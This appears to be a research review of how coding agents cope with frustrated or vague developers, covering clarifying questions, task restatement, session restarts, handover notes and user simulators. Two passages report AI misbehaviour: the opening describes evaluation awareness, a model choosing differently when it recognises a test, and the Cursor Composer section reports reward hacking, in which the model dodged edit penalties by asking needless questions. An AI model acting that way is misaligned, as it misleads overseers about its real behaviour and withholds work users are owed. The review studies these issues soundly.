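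Test scores are harder to trust when a model can recognise a test. Anthropic found signs in 43% of its automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, that awareness of being tested had influenced one of the model's choices. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. A model might stand up to a simulated angry user because it has recognised the simulation, but give in to a real angry user.

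An agent can hold its position without discouraging the user. In Parikh's conversations, Anthropic's models gave in less than those of the other large companies, and they were also unusually likely to acknowledge the user's feelings and offer an alternative. They held firm and offered an alternative in 63% of conversations in the first set and 91% in the second, compared with averages of 45% and 63% for all models. When the developer asks the agent to remove the failing tests, it might similarly reply, "This has taken far too long. The tests fail because the phone app would lose orders, so I've kept them and split the list in the browser instead."

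## Experiments on asking the user a question

Running the code can show whether a page works, but not which kind of page the developer wanted. When the instruction doesn't specify this, the agent has to guess or ask. In experiments, answers help agents a great deal, but agents often don't ask for them. Nearly all of these experiments use a patient user simulator, so they don't measure how much a question burdens a developer who is already annoyed.

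### Removing details from software tasks

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) started with 500 real reports from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software issues that human reviewers had judged clear enough to solve. GPT-4o replaced each report with a short summary that kept the general problem but omitted details such as code snippets and error messages. Agents worked under three conditions: with the full report, with only the summary, and with the summary plus a simulated user they had to question. The simulated user answered from the full report, or said it didn't have the information if the report didn't contain it.

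All six models solved significantly more tasks when they asked the user questions, up to 74% more than with the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of the score it got with the full report. Deepseek-v2 reached 59% and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

These percentages make the questions look more effective than they were, because agents can solve some tasks without the missing details. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) reports a similar test in which the agent solved 22.4% of vague tasks without any questions, 35.6% when GPT-5 wrote questions for it, and 41.6% with the full reports. With questions, the agent reached 86% of its score on the full reports, but it reached 54% without them. The answers closed about 69% of the gap between the vague tasks and the full reports.

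### Whether the agents noticed

In a second test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave each agent either a full report or a summary and let it choose whether to ask. The mildest prompt told the agent to ask if anything was unclear. The strongest told it that success depended on having every relevant detail.

| Model | Didn't ask about a vague task (mild prompt) | Didn't ask about a vague task (strong prompt) | Asked about a clear task (mild prompt) | Asked about a clear task (strong prompt) |
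|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |

Only Sonnet 4 improved in both respects with the stronger prompt. Sonnet 3.5 and Llama asked more about everything, and Deepseek asked less. The test counted only questions in the agent's first three steps.

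The models also differed in what they asked. The Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and then ask about what they couldn't find. Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task and Qwen roughly six, but they gained about the same amount of new information. In one task, Sonnet 4 asked which method failed on a certain kind of input and got the method's name in reply. In another task, Llama asked about known workarounds and learned nothing. Qwen sometimes asked which files to change and then searched for them anyway.

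All of these models are now old. The summaries were also vaguer than most real reports, and they were vague from the start. A developer who writes "Still broken. Just fix it." has already sent several messages, and the agent may still have the answer in its context. Asking would therefore probably help less in a degraded session, and the agent would be more likely to ask about something the developer has already explained.

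### Newer agents

Newer models also miss many of the questions they should ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps into each of 300 software and database tasks. The gaps were missing facts, ambiguous requests or contradictions. On the software tasks, four models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 asked about only 24% to 36% of the gaps. They passed 67% to 85% of the tasks when given all the information, but no more than about 10% when they had to ask for it.

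That collapse is partly due to the design, because an agent had to close every gap in a task to pass. A typical task had four gaps, so an agent with a 36% chance of closing each one would close all of them less than 2% of the time.

Most gaps became visible only once the agent started work. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore, but 11% when it could only read the request. Contradictions were the least affected by this restriction, since the request often contained both conflicting statements. In the orders-page session, the agent can likewise compare message 4 with "Don't change the API" without opening a file, as long as message 1 is still in its context.

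Current models can ask useful questions when told to. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks built from freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agents questioned a simulated client and then built the software without further help. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6% of the tasks without asking, 49% after asking and 75% with the complete requirements. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% after asking. The instructions told the agents to ask about critical details, so the study doesn't show whether they would ask unprompted.

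*CONTRA* (Fang, Li et al., 2026) found that GPT-5.5, though at low reasoning effort, asked only 15% of the important questions on short programming problems when left to decide for itself. The paper's method has the model list many possible questions and propose two answers to each. The model then writes three programs for each answer and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two answers lead to consistently different results. This raised the share of important questions asked to 37%, but the share of its questions that were on target fell from 59% to 50%.

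Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, used a separate agent to spot missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this raised the success rate on vague tasks from 61.2% to 69.4%. When Fang and colleagues tried the approach on their own problems, it helped only a little, finding 24% of the important questions compared with 19% for models left to decide for themselves.

### How Composer learned to avoid editing

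Agents asked clarifying questions in only about 3% of the Claude Code turns in SWE-chat. Training could make them ask more often, but a badly designed reward can teach a model to ask for the wrong reasons. This happened at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that Cursor turns those reactions into rewards and can release an updated model every five hours.

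Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by not writing any. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, and its editing rate began to drop sharply. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the behaviour, but hasn't published the old or new formula. *The Agent Learns to Dodge*, a commentary from March 2026, adds that the rate of questions climbed. That seems likely, but Cursor's post only charts the edits.

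To see how this can happen, suppose an accepted edit earns 1 point, a rejected edit loses 1 and a question scores 0. If the user has a 40% chance of accepting an edit, making it loses 0.2 points on average, so the model scores higher by asking a question, even if the answer is useless. Frustrated users probably reject more edits, so a model trained this way might ask them the most questions. This is an inference, because Cursor doesn't report results for frustrated users.

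A better reward would distinguish useful questions from useless ones. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. It also received a bonus at the end based on the share of gaps it found. The model improved at both asking questions and completing tasks.

Ignoring the bonus, a question is worth asking under this system if it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. That threshold is low for an annoyed user, and raising the penalty to 0.3 would raise it to 50%. The system also needs a list of the real gaps, which the researchers had because they created the gaps themselves. Nobody has such a list for live sessions like Cursor's.

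### A cost rule for asking

An agent should ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the loss from asking. If an agent has a 30% chance of misreading a request and wasting 10 minutes of the developer's time, guessing wastes 3 minutes on average, so the agent should ask a one-minute question but not a four-minute one. If a wrong guess would instead destroy 300 minutes of work, guessing wastes 90 minutes on average and both questions are worth asking. These numbers are invented, as are those in the examples below.

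*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version. For each possible answer, the agent estimates how well its best action would turn out. It averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the expected result of acting immediately. The agent should ask if the difference outweighs the burden of asking. A question therefore has no value if every answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the agent is.

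The simple rule assumes that the user's answer is right. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalised agents, derives a correction that subtracts the chance of a wrong answer from the chance of a wrong guess. If 10% of answers are wrong, the question in the first example saves 2 minutes instead of 3.

The arithmetic is sound, but models may estimate the probabilities and penalties badly. Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flights and shopping, where it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to customer service, but there it didn't reduce the burden on users and made the questions less productive. The rule is probably more useful to an agent as a rough guide than as an exact calculation.

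### Trying something and stating the assumption

The agent can also make a reversible attempt and tell the user what it assumed. For example, it could write, "I've assumed the API must stay as it is, so I split the list in the browser." The user only has to read that sentence to see whether the assumption is right.

Suppose the sentence takes 0.2 minutes to read, and correcting a wrong assumption takes 2 minutes. If the assumption has a 30% chance of being wrong, the attempt takes 0.2 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 minutes on average.

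| Option | Average cost if a wrong guess wastes 10 minutes | Average cost if it destroys 300 minutes of work |
|---|---|---|
| Guess without saying so | 3 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Ask a one-minute question | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Ask a four-minute question | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Make a reversible attempt and state the assumption | 0.8 minutes | Unavailable if the action is irreversible |

The attempt saves time only if the developer reads the sentence stating the agent's assumption. If the developer misses it half the time, and a missed mistake wastes the full 10 minutes, the average loss rises to 2 minutes and the one-minute question becomes the better choice. An annoyed developer may well skim, so the agent should put the assumption at the top of its reply.

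The attempt should also be short if the agent is unsure of the goal itself. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues gave agents missing information at different points in their work. In one set of tool-use tasks, agents that learned the goal a tenth of the way through had a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries. The chance was 50% for agents that learned it three tenths of the way through and 40% for those that never did.

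Late information about constraints was more useful. On coding tasks, the chance was 81% when the constraint arrived early, 68% when it arrived nine tenths of the way through and 56% when it never arrived. The experiment used only 18 coding tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain. But telling the agent late in a session that it has broken a constraint can still help.

None of these experiments compared stating an assumption with asking a question. The case for making a reversible attempt rests on the arithmetic and on how easily the user can spot and undo a mistake.

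### How frustration changes the calculation

A question probably bothers a user more when they are frustrated. Vanik found requests for permission annoying enough to write a stop hook that answered them automatically. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence about which questions people find tiring. They had two annotators compare pairs of customer-service conversations containing equal numbers of questions. The annotators picked the conversation with the less useful questions as more tiring 74% of the time. They picked the one with the wordier questions only 57% of the time, which is close to chance.

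The annotators were reading transcripts, not waiting for help with their own problem. Needless questions probably bother an annoyed developer even more, but this is an inference.

Frustration may also make a wrong guess more likely. A message like "Still broken. Just fix it." doesn't describe the fault, and several failed attempts suggest that the agent has misunderstood something. This is an inference too, but it is a reason for an agent not to stop asking questions just because the user is angry.

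Suppose that with a calm user the agent has a 20% chance of guessing wrong, which wastes 10 minutes, and that asking a question takes 1 minute. Guessing wastes 2 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. With a frustrated user, the chance of a wrong guess might rise to 40%, so that guessing wastes 4 minutes on average. The agent should still ask if the question now takes 3 minutes, but not if it takes 5. A frustrated user may also answer carelessly. If 20% of the answers are wrong, asking saves only 2 of those 4 minutes, so even the three-minute question isn't worth asking.

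### Questions an annoyed user can answer

Before asking the user, the agent should check what it can find out for itself. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 100 sessions from SWE-chat. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, 52% could have been inferred from the project. But agents often fail to infer them. In the paper's benchmark, where the project contained all the missing requirements, success rates for eight leading models were 53 to 67 points lower with partial instructions than with complete ones.

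Before asking a question, the agent should also check what the user has already said. Zhang and colleagues had agents compare each proposed question with a record of the user's exact words and the agents' findings. This reduced the estimated burden on users by 13% with little loss of success. Reviewing questions without such a record made the results slightly worse. Keeping the user's answers in a project file might help in Claude Code, since its summaries of long sessions can lose details.

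It is usually best to ask an annoyed user only one question, although this lowers the agent's performance. In the customer-service tests, a limit of one question cut the burden on users by 73%. The agents kept 86% of their overall score but only 49% of the gain from unlimited questions. Models that ask more don't necessarily gain more. On telephone-support tasks without a limit, GPT-6 Astra gained 32 points from an average of 1.6 questions, while GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points from 5.7 questions. When Zhang and colleagues applied an illustrative penalty for using the user's attention, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one. An annoyed user would presumably mind each question more, which favours the lower limit.

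An agent should ask about something the user knows. Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to favour questions that users could answer and that were likely to help with the task. It asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5, and led to about as many solved tasks. When a PDF had a fault, the small model asked for a screenshot, while GPT-5 asked about spacing in the intermediate files, which most users wouldn't know.

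A question that needs only a one-word answer should take the user less time, but none of these studies tested this on annoyed users. In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a user asks for code to "organize" a list. One model asked whether that meant sorting it, and in which direction. Another began by asking about the structure of the items, which a coding agent could often learn from the data.

After message 4 in the orders-page session, the agent could check how the API works and then ask, "May I add an optional page setting to the API? Existing requests would still return every order." The developer can answer yes or no. If the developer has already written "Stop asking", the agent could leave the API alone, split the list in the browser and tell the developer it did so.

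## Experiments on restating the task and starting afresh

By the third or fourth message, the developer may have told the agent everything it needs, but with failed attempts in between. Language models perform much worse when instructions are spread across several messages like this than when the same instructions are in a single message. Repeating the instructions recovers part of the lost performance.

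### Splitting an instruction into pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into short pieces. The first piece gives the general aim, and each later one adds a detail. In one maths problem, the first piece is the question of how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and later pieces give how many snowballs Jay makes in an hour and how many melt. A user simulator revealed at most one piece per turn until the model answered correctly or the pieces ran out.

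Three of the six tasks involved programming. These are the average scores of the 15 models, out of 100, worked out from the published results:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| SQL database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| API calls | 90 | 89 | 51 |

Across all six tasks, scores fell by an average of 39% when the pieces arrived one at a time. The middle column shows that the rewording explains little of the drop. In a smaller test of two models, splitting an instruction into just two pieces lowered scores.

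Each model attempted each instruction ten times, which let Laban and Hayashi separate lost ability from lost reliability. They measured ability by the 90th percentile of the ten scores, which is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A model that solves a problem in six runs out of ten gets 100 on both measures, and one that always fails gets 0 on both. Splitting the instructions lowered ability by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. The models could often still do the task on a good run, so another try had a fair chance of working.

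### How a wrong guess persists

The models often answered before they had the details. On the Python and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average if the first full answer came in the first fifth, and 64.4 if it came in the last fifth. Later answers tended to build on earlier wrong ones instead of replacing them. The final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instructions. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer. In a summarising task, the models cited documents from the first and last turns more than those from the middle.

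The orders-page session could go wrong in the same way. The agent's first guess was infinite scroll. Suppose after message 2 it adds page buttons but leaves the scrolling code in place, and the two interfere. After message 3, it adds a patch on top of both. The developer has written 18 words by then, and the agent's code and explanations fill most of the context.

The timing figures are only a correlation, because Laban and Hayashi didn't make any model wait. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested the cause more directly by removing the model's earlier answers from the context. Performance on the split maths problems partly recovered, and in the recovered cases the earlier answers had often confused the model.

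The simulated user in these experiments never complained, and its messages kept adding useful details, whereas a frustrated user's "Still broken. Just fix it." adds almost nothing. The models also couldn't run their code to check it, as a coding agent can.

### Repeating the user's instructions

Laban and Hayashi tried two remedies on four of the tasks, including all three programming ones. The user repeated all the earlier messages either once, at the end, or at every turn.

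| Model | One piece per turn | Repeated at every turn | Repeated once at the end | All pieces in one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 84.4 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 | 90.9 |

Repeating everything at the end recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o mini and 52% for GPT-4o, measured against their scores on the original instructions (86.8 and 93.0). Repeating it at every turn recovered 31% and 18%.

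Laban and Hayashi call the first remedy unrealistic, since nobody knows in advance which turn will be the last. That matters less in a coding session, because the agent can restate the goal whenever the user pushes back. The remedy also gave the model one extra attempt, which may explain some of the gain.

The last two columns are the most useful comparison for deciding whether to start again. In both, the model has all the information in one message, but in the first it also has its earlier answers in context. Without those answers, GPT-4o scored 14 points higher and GPT-4o mini 18.

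### If the restatement is wrong

In these tests, the restatement was always accurate because it repeated the user's own messages. An agent that summarises the goal in its own words can get it wrong. After message 4, it might write, "Goal: numbered pages, with the server sending 20 orders at a time." This summary sounds reasonable but omits the rule about the API.

GPT-4o's scores give a rough idea of how accurate a restatement needs to be. If a wrong restatement always ruins the task and the user never notices, restating raises the average score only when the restatement is right more than 77% of the time (59.1 ÷ 76.6). Moving to a new session lowers the threshold to 65%, because a clean context helps more. But the new session doesn't contain the original messages, so the agent can't check the restatement against them. Both thresholds are lower if the user reads the restatement and corrects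 it.

Some evidence suggests that a model's restatement can help. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a second model to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions, which significantly reduced the drop in performance. Their rewriter used patterns from past interactions, which an agent may not have for a new user.

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which agents stored confident but wrong readings of a task and kept acting on them. An agent should therefore quote the user's constraints word for word and label anything it has inferred.

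### Newer models and coding agents

On short tasks, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 39% to 33% when Laban's team repeated the tests on models from GPT-5 onward, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. Laban suspects that users who change their minds would cause steeper drops than the simulated users did.

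Other researchers have found drops of different sizes. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports an average loss of 17% across ten models on factual questions. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of agents that use tools, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because the judge couldn't see tool results from earlier requests.

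Training can remove much of the problem. The method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75% to 100% of the loss. In *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives in Pieces* (2026), Luo, Liu and colleagues trained models to keep a short running memory instead of the full history. These models did better than ones trained on the full history, even when both could see the full history.

In mid-2026, coding agents still did much worse on larger tasks when the requirements were revealed gradually. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) gave agents 75 software tasks, either stating all the requirements at the start or having a simulated user reveal them over time. The user was modelled on the expert nitpickers in SWE-chat. With the simulated user, Opus 4.8's success rate fell from 50.7% to 26.7% and GPT-5.5's from 48.0% to 24.7%. About a third of the failure labels were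 for requirements the agent forgot. Another 12% were for requirements the user never mentioned, so part of the drop wasn't the agent's fault.

The newest agents seem to handle vague messages better. *UserSWE* compared a user who was always clear and correct with one who was sometimes vague or wrong about the cause of a bug. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with more credit for solving a task in fewer turns. With the less helpful user, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.688 to 0.668 and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.656 to 0.580, while Kimi K3's rose slightly. These users still reported what was wrong after each turn, so they were more helpful than a developer who writes only "Just fix it."

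### When to abandon a session

Anthropic's *Best practices* for Claude Code advises users to start again after two failed corrections on the same issue. The user runs the `/clear` command, which empties the context, and then writes a better prompt using what they have learned. By this rule, the developer of the orders page would start again instead of sending message 4. Anthropic says a clean session with a better prompt almost always beats a long one full of corrections, but gives no data to support this. Laban and Hayashi similarly suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said so far, then taking the result to a new conversation.

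Research on failed repairs partly supports this. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) found that debugging quickly becomes less effective with repeated attempts. According to *Failure as a Process* (2026), further repairs rarely help once a coding agent has committed to a wrong diagnosis, and successful recoveries are much shorter than failed ones.

*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against restarting. It used 147,002 recorded runs to compare continuing a run with abandoning it partway and starting again, under the same total limit on text. Continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of 224 comparisons. But the restarts came before anyone knew whether the first run would fail, and the second run received no new information. The result is a good reason not to restart early on a hunch, but it provides little evidence about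 restarting with a better prompt after two failures.

A restart also seems to work better when it keeps something from the first attempt. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a system that stops runs likely to fail. Carrying over the code edits from the stopped runs raised its success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch raised it only to 66.8%. Going back without a new idea can achieve little. In *PAUSE* (2026), agents that returned to just before their first code edit and continued without help recovered only 9 of 223 failed tasks.

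Bad code stays in the project after the conversation is cleared. In *EvoCode-Bench* (2026), agents built software over several rounds, and their performance declined largely because of problems that had accumulated in the files. Claude Code's rewind feature can restore the conversation, the code or both to an earlier point. It doesn't undo changes made through shell commands, so the agent should check for any that remain.

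### Whether notes about a failure help

Ye and colleagues tested what information to give a model when it retries a failed task. They took 181 failed attempts by GPT-5.4 mini to fix real Python bugs and had the model retry each one from the original files. With no information about the first attempt, it fixed 29.8%. Adding the transcript, a lesson written by the model, a list of test failures, or both the lesson and the list raised this by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points, but none of the gains was statistically significant.

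The lesson did no better than the transcript it summarised. This is slightly surprising, since failed answers left in the context did harm in the other experiments. The model may have been less likely to build on the transcript because it appeared in a fresh context, clearly labelled as a failed attempt.

Telling the model only that an earlier attempt had failed produced no significant improvement. In a follow-up with the same model, the fix rate was 12.2 points higher with the transcript than with this notice, so a useful note probably needs to include what was tried. When the model was given the earlier test results, its retries broke other tests more often, which is a reason to run the full test suite afterwards.

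### What a handover note should carry

A handover note is a short message that lets a new session continue the work. After message 4 in the orders-page session, it could contain the following:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Page numbers on the orders page. The user asked for "pagination", then rejected infinite scroll and wrote "Page numbers." |
| Constraints in force | "Don't change the API." The user hasn't explicitly withdrawn this. |
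| Failed attempts | Infinite scroll: rejected. Page buttons: clicking "2" does nothing, cause unknown. Server limited to 20 orders: API tests fail. |
| Open conflict | "Make the server send 20 at a time" may override the API rule. Settle this before editing the server. |
| State of the files | Server change reversed. Scrolling code still present. Page buttons present but not working. |
| Final check | Open the page, click "2", and run all the tests, including those for the API. |

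The note lists the cause as "cause unknown" because the agent's last diagnosis was wrong, and passing it on could lead the new session to repeat the mistake. The note leaves the conflict open because choosing a side would hide a decision that belongs to the developer.

The entry on files draws on *ReTerm* (2026), which trains agents to recover from failed attempts. *ReTerm* instructs the agent to decide whether to keep, repair, isolate or discard whatever the failed attempt left behind, and to write a new test from the original task, because the old agent may have misunderstood the task when it wrote its own tests.

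Since breakdowns often recur in a project's next session, the note should at least make the agent less likely to build infinite scroll again. But an annoyed developer may not want to restart or read a long note. The agent could instead give the note to a subagent, a helper that Claude Code runs in a separate context. The developer would then only need to check the goal and settle the open conflict. None of these studies tested this arrangement with frustrated users.

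## Replaying sessions with a simulated user

A recorded session shows how one user responded to one agent, so it can't show what would have happened if the agent had behaved differently. In the orders-page session, the developer wrote "No. Page numbers." because the agent had built infinite scroll. If another agent builds numbered pages straight away, that message makes no sense, and nobody knows what the developer would have written instead. Comparing sessions with and without questions from the agent can also mislead, because Claude Code asks more on complex tasks, so its questions could look harmful even if they helped.

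A user simulator lets researchers give several agents the same work, and it replies to whatever each one does. Randomly assigning agent behaviours to real frustrated users would be slower and would annoy a lot of people.

### Scripts and personas

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns 109 real coding sessions into tasks that new agents can attempt. For each task, a language model plays the user, following a script that lists the recorded messages and when to send each one. After every agent turn, the simulated user either sends a message or stays silent. The script keeps the simulated user close to the real one, but it contains no suitable message when a new agent does something unexpected.

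Across seven models, the more capable ones needed less correction. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 63% of the tasks and drew an average of 1.38 corrections, while MiniMax-2.7 solved 40% and drew 2.17. (A hint of doubt counts as a fifth of a correction.)

Raghavendra and colleagues gave their simulated user a persona, a terse expert nitpicker, instead of a script. They compared it with a neutral user who gave the requirements when asked. With the nitpicker, four of the five models solved fewer tasks, by 2.7 to 6.7 percentage points, and needed nearly twice as many exchanges. But the nitpicker also revealed the requirements in smaller pieces, so the drop doesn't show that terseness itself did harm.

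### How SWE-WhatIf models the user

*SWE-WhatIf* replaces the script with a description of what the user wanted. Language models draft, check and revise this description using the recording. It contains the user's intents, each of which is an outcome or piece of information the user wanted. Each intent has criteria that must be met before the user would accept the result, and conditions, which are the circumstances that led the user to raise or drop the intent.

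For the orders page, one intent might be to show the orders in numbered pages, with the criteria that each number opens its page and the API stays the same. Another might be to push the work to main, but only if the pages work.

Conditions on the simulated user's requests let a replay depart from the recorded session. In one recorded session, a review of the agent's patch suggested adding a short hint for people using the program, and the user then asked for it. In one replay, the new agent's review didn't suggest a hint, and the simulated user never mentioned one. In another, the review made a similar suggestion, and the simulated user asked for the hint.

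The simulator takes three steps after each agent turn. Suppose the agent has added page buttons, but clicking "2" does nothing.

1. **Assess.** A language model checks the work against the criteria and conditions. The buttons exist, but they don't open any pages.
2. **Update.** Ordinary code updates the status of each intent. The first remains unsatisfied, so pushing to main remains blocked.
3. **Respond.** A language model picks what to raise next and writes it in the user's style, perhaps as "clicking 2 does nothing".

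The simulated user abandons an intent if none of its criteria change for four agent turns. The replay ends when every intent is satisfied, dropped or abandoned, or when nothing changes for seven turns.

The simulator's replies were closer than any rival simulator's to what the real user wrote at the same point in the recorded session. But a judge model scored the similarity at only 53 out of 100 for single replies and 45 for three replies in a row.

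### A score that counts messages

A second language model lists the user's goals from the recording, and a judge decides which of them the new agent met. The score also depends on how much the user had to write:

Score = percentage of goals met × (real user's messages + 1) ÷ (simulated user's messages + 1)

Both message counts leave out the opening request. In the invented results below, the real user sent four messages after it.

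| New agent | Goals met | Simulated messages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does most of the work with little steering | 80% | 2 | 80 × 5 ÷ 3 = 133 |
| Asks one more question and finishes everything | 100% | 3 | 100 × 5 ÷ 4 = 125 |
| Finishes everything after many corrections | 100% | 7 | 100 × 5 ÷ 8 = 62.5 |

The second agent scores lower than the first, although most developers would gladly answer one question to get the whole job done. Going from two messages to three lowers the score by a quarter, so the answer must raise the share of goals met by a third to keep the score the same. A one-word answer also lowers the score as much as a long complaint. Wu and colleagues' count of corrections is better suited to studying clarifying questions, because it doesn't include answers to them.

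### The test on 89 sessions

To test whether the simulator responds sensibly to new behaviour, *SWE-WhatIf* replayed 89 sessions with two versions of Claude Code. A language model listed every action the real user had pushed back on. One version had instructions to repeat those actions and the other to avoid them. For example, if the user had complained that the original agent committed all the prepared changes, the first version always committed them all, while the second checked with the user first.

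Each agent attempted each task twice. The agent that avoided the rejected actions did better on 52 tasks, worse on 23, and tied on 14, for a win rate of 66.3% with ties counted as half a win. With the three other simulators, its win rate was 51% to 56%, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance.

The result validates the simulator to some extent, but it doesn't show that avoiding rejected actions is a good policy. The test assumes that the second agent should do better and checks whether the simulator detects the difference. That agent's instructions were also written with knowledge of the user's later complaints, and no agent has that knowledge in a live session. Neither agent had a policy for degraded instructions, such as asking a question when the user becomes vague.

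Some of the 23 losses may be due to the scoring formula, which penalises an agent for the extra reply it needs when it checks before committing.

### The best agent depends on the user

*SWE-WhatIf* also ranked five models on 58 of the tasks. The table gives each model's average score overall, by whether the opening request was brief or detailed, and by whether the task included requests that arose only in certain situations, such as after a failed test.

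| Model | All tasks | Brief request | Detailed request | With situational requests | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81.6 | 90.7 | 70.5 | 85.0 | 79.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78.0 | 87.9 | 65.8 | 89.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 77.2 | 76.4 | 78.1 | 63.2 | 86.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 71.7 | 69.4 | 74.5 | 63.7 | 76.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 64.3 | 63.0 | 68.2 |

GPT-6 Sol came first when users gave details at the start and when no new requests depended on what happened during the session. The Claude models did better when users opened briefly and when they made requests that did depend on it. A developer whose messages become short after a failed test is more like the users in these latter tasks, but those users were brief from the start. Each group contains only 23 to 35 tasks, with one attempt per model, so the smaller gaps mean little.

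The overall ranking of the five models disagreed with Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions, about one pair of models, while SWE-Together's ranking disagreed about two. This is weak support for the simulator because five models make only ten pairs.

### Sixteen people replay their own sessions

In a separate study, 16 people each supplied one of their own sessions and predicted how three agents would rank on part of it. They then read replays of up to three turns without knowing which agent was which, and ranked the agents again. Fourteen changed their ranking and ten changed their first choice. Twelve said they had learned that a smaller, cheaper model was good enough.

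Those changes are about what chance would produce. If the second ranking were unrelated to the first, about 13 of the 16 people would change their order and about 11 would change their favourite. Either people are poor at predicting which agent will suit them, or three turns are too few for a stable judgement.

The participants' opinions of their simulated selves are more informative. They marked 49% of the simulated user's replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as unlike them. Five participants found the simulated user wordier or more formal than they were. Three said it kept insisting on something they would have let go, such as a live test after the agent had explained that it couldn't run one.

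### Simulated anger

None of these simulators is designed to imitate an angry user, but *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduces one that is. Each time the agent reports a failure, or still hasn't finished after the simulated user has supplied everything it needs, the user becomes more likely to send an angry message. The message may be abuse, a threat or a demand to hurry up, and the user stays cynical after the first outburst.

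These are the success rates in percent with a cooperative user and then with an impatient one:

| Model | Travel and restaurant bookings | Airline and retail service | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 92.7 → 90.7 | 45.5 → 45.1 | 50.3 → 45.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23.6 → 26.7 | 12.0 → 8.8 | 46.1 → 46.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 48.3 → 41.0 | 27.9 → 24.8 | 29.4 → 24.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 77.8 → 69.4 | 41.4 → 37.6 | not given |
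| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 → 47.5 | 21.8 → 17.8 | not given |

Only the last column involves code, and there the models discussed a program with the user but had no tools to run it. All five models are now old. In the booking and service tasks, they apologised far more to impatient users. Shim and colleagues think the apologies made things worse by using up some of the 30 steps allowed for each task and giving the user more reason to be angry.

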